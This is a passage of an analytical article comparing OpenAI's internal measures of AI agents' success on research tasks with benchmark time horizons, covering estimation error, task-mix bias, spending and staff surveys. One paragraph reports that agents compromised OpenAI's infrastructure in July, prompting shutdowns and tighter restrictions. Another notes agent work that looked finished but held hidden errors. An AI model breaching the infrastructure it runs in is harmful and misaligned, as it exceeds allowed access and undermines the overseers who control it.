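If OpenAI's estimates describe one of its own researchers, and METR's range of 5 to 18 times applies, a task that takes that person 16 minutes might take an outsider between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The benchmark estimate of nine hours would then be about two to seven times too high.

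Familiarity with the code could therefore account for most of the gap, measured in doublings, but only if OpenAI's classifier estimated how long an insider would take. The September post refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the classifier estimated the time for an ordinary skilled programmer, OpenAI's estimates and the benchmarks already use the same kind of person, and familiarity doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI could settle this by timing its own staff and some outsiders on a sample of the tasks.

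Errors in the estimated times also make the fitted curve flatter than the true one, so the 80% horizon comes out too short. If some tasks in the two- to four-hour group really take one hour and others take eight, the groups overlap and their success rates move closer together. If the errors are equally large every month, they lower the horizon but explain little of why the curve flattened between March and October.

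Naam accepts that METR understood the difference between experts and newcomers, and that *AI 2027* had warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones. So his criticism applies most directly to readers who take a nine-hour horizon to mean that an agent can do a day of a researcher's work.

### Staff choose what to delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change as they learn what the agents can do. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that its figures therefore do not isolate changes in capability.

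Success rates differ enough between kinds of work for a change in the mix of tasks to matter. If researchers delegated only monitoring training runs and writing code that runs models for users, and agents' success rates stayed fixed at 79% and 25% respectively, then increasing monitoring from 20% to 40% of tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47%. In September, OpenAI reported notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the kinds of work where agents succeed most often.

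But researchers also delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on, which would lower the success rate. If a researcher gives an agent harder work each time a better model arrives, the success rate might stay the same even as the agent's ability doubles. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear. OpenAI could reduce the bias by reporting success for a fixed mix of tasks, or by rerunning a set of March tasks with each new model.

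The internal figures also average over the models people used, whereas a benchmark trend line follows the best model available. OpenAI said a shift to more expensive models may be one reason its agent spending was higher in October. If some staff were still using cheaper models, the average would understate what the best model could do.

### Did real work fall further behind?

OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's index, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At five points per doubling, that means the time horizon doubles every 3.7 months. The rough calculation from OpenAI's internal tasks, which covers a similar period, gives a doubling time of five months at 50% reliability and 19 months at 80%.

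If all three rates were right and lasted a year, the benchmark horizon would grow about tenfold, the internal 50% horizon about fivefold, and the internal 80% horizon by a little more than half. The gap would then widen, as Naam says, by a factor of about two at 50% reliability and more than six at 80%. The figure of 3.7 months is uncertain too, because OpenAI's index includes tests that the company developed itself and the rule of five points per doubling comes from older models.

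A trend is also hard to measure over the four months from June to October. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow only 2.2-fold in that time, about as much as the two-point changes in the earlier table altered the 80% horizon.

OpenAI also changed its research systems during those months. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its infrastructure, it shut down the service that runs its training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August it limited work with GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments. The computing power researchers gave to reinforcement learning experiments with models of that class fell by a further 59% over the following week.

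These measures applied to research and training environments, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they affected the success of its coding agents. They could have if agents lost access to systems they needed or researchers had to rebuild their workflows. A slowdown that began in July and ended once staff had adapted would be weak evidence about progress in 2027.

Before OpenAI published these figures, people already disagreed about whether the gap between tidy benchmark tasks and messy real ones would close. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the nature of that gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. It describes attempts to measure the gap with simulated vending machines, live events organised by agents, and a real café and shop with AI managers. These experiments test agents on work that nobody has simplified for them, but each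 is a single case and none gives a doubling time. OpenAI's data are flawed but cover far more work, so they are a better basis for a trend.

### Why researchers pay for agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers used agents heavily despite the low success rates. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Running time per researcher had grown from half an eight-hour day in May to 5.7 such days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so the dollar figures are a better measure of how much people use the agents than of what the work is worth.

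In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 30% of the team's computing power. These trades were hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of the agents' value. But they suggest that an 80% success rate without help is a stricter standard than many researchers need, since they can discard a failed attempt or correct the agent partway through.

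Agents are less useful when their failures are hard to see. TechRadar describes complaints that work that looked finished contained errors and needed substantial correction. For tasks where this happens, the 80% horizon is closer to what a researcher needs to know, and even an 80% success rate may be too low.

The choice of standard also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company defined the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. That definition allows for corrections and excludes vague requests, so it is compatible with a success rate of 35% on unaided tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's figure of 16 minutes is for work that a researcher could hand over, usually without having to step in.
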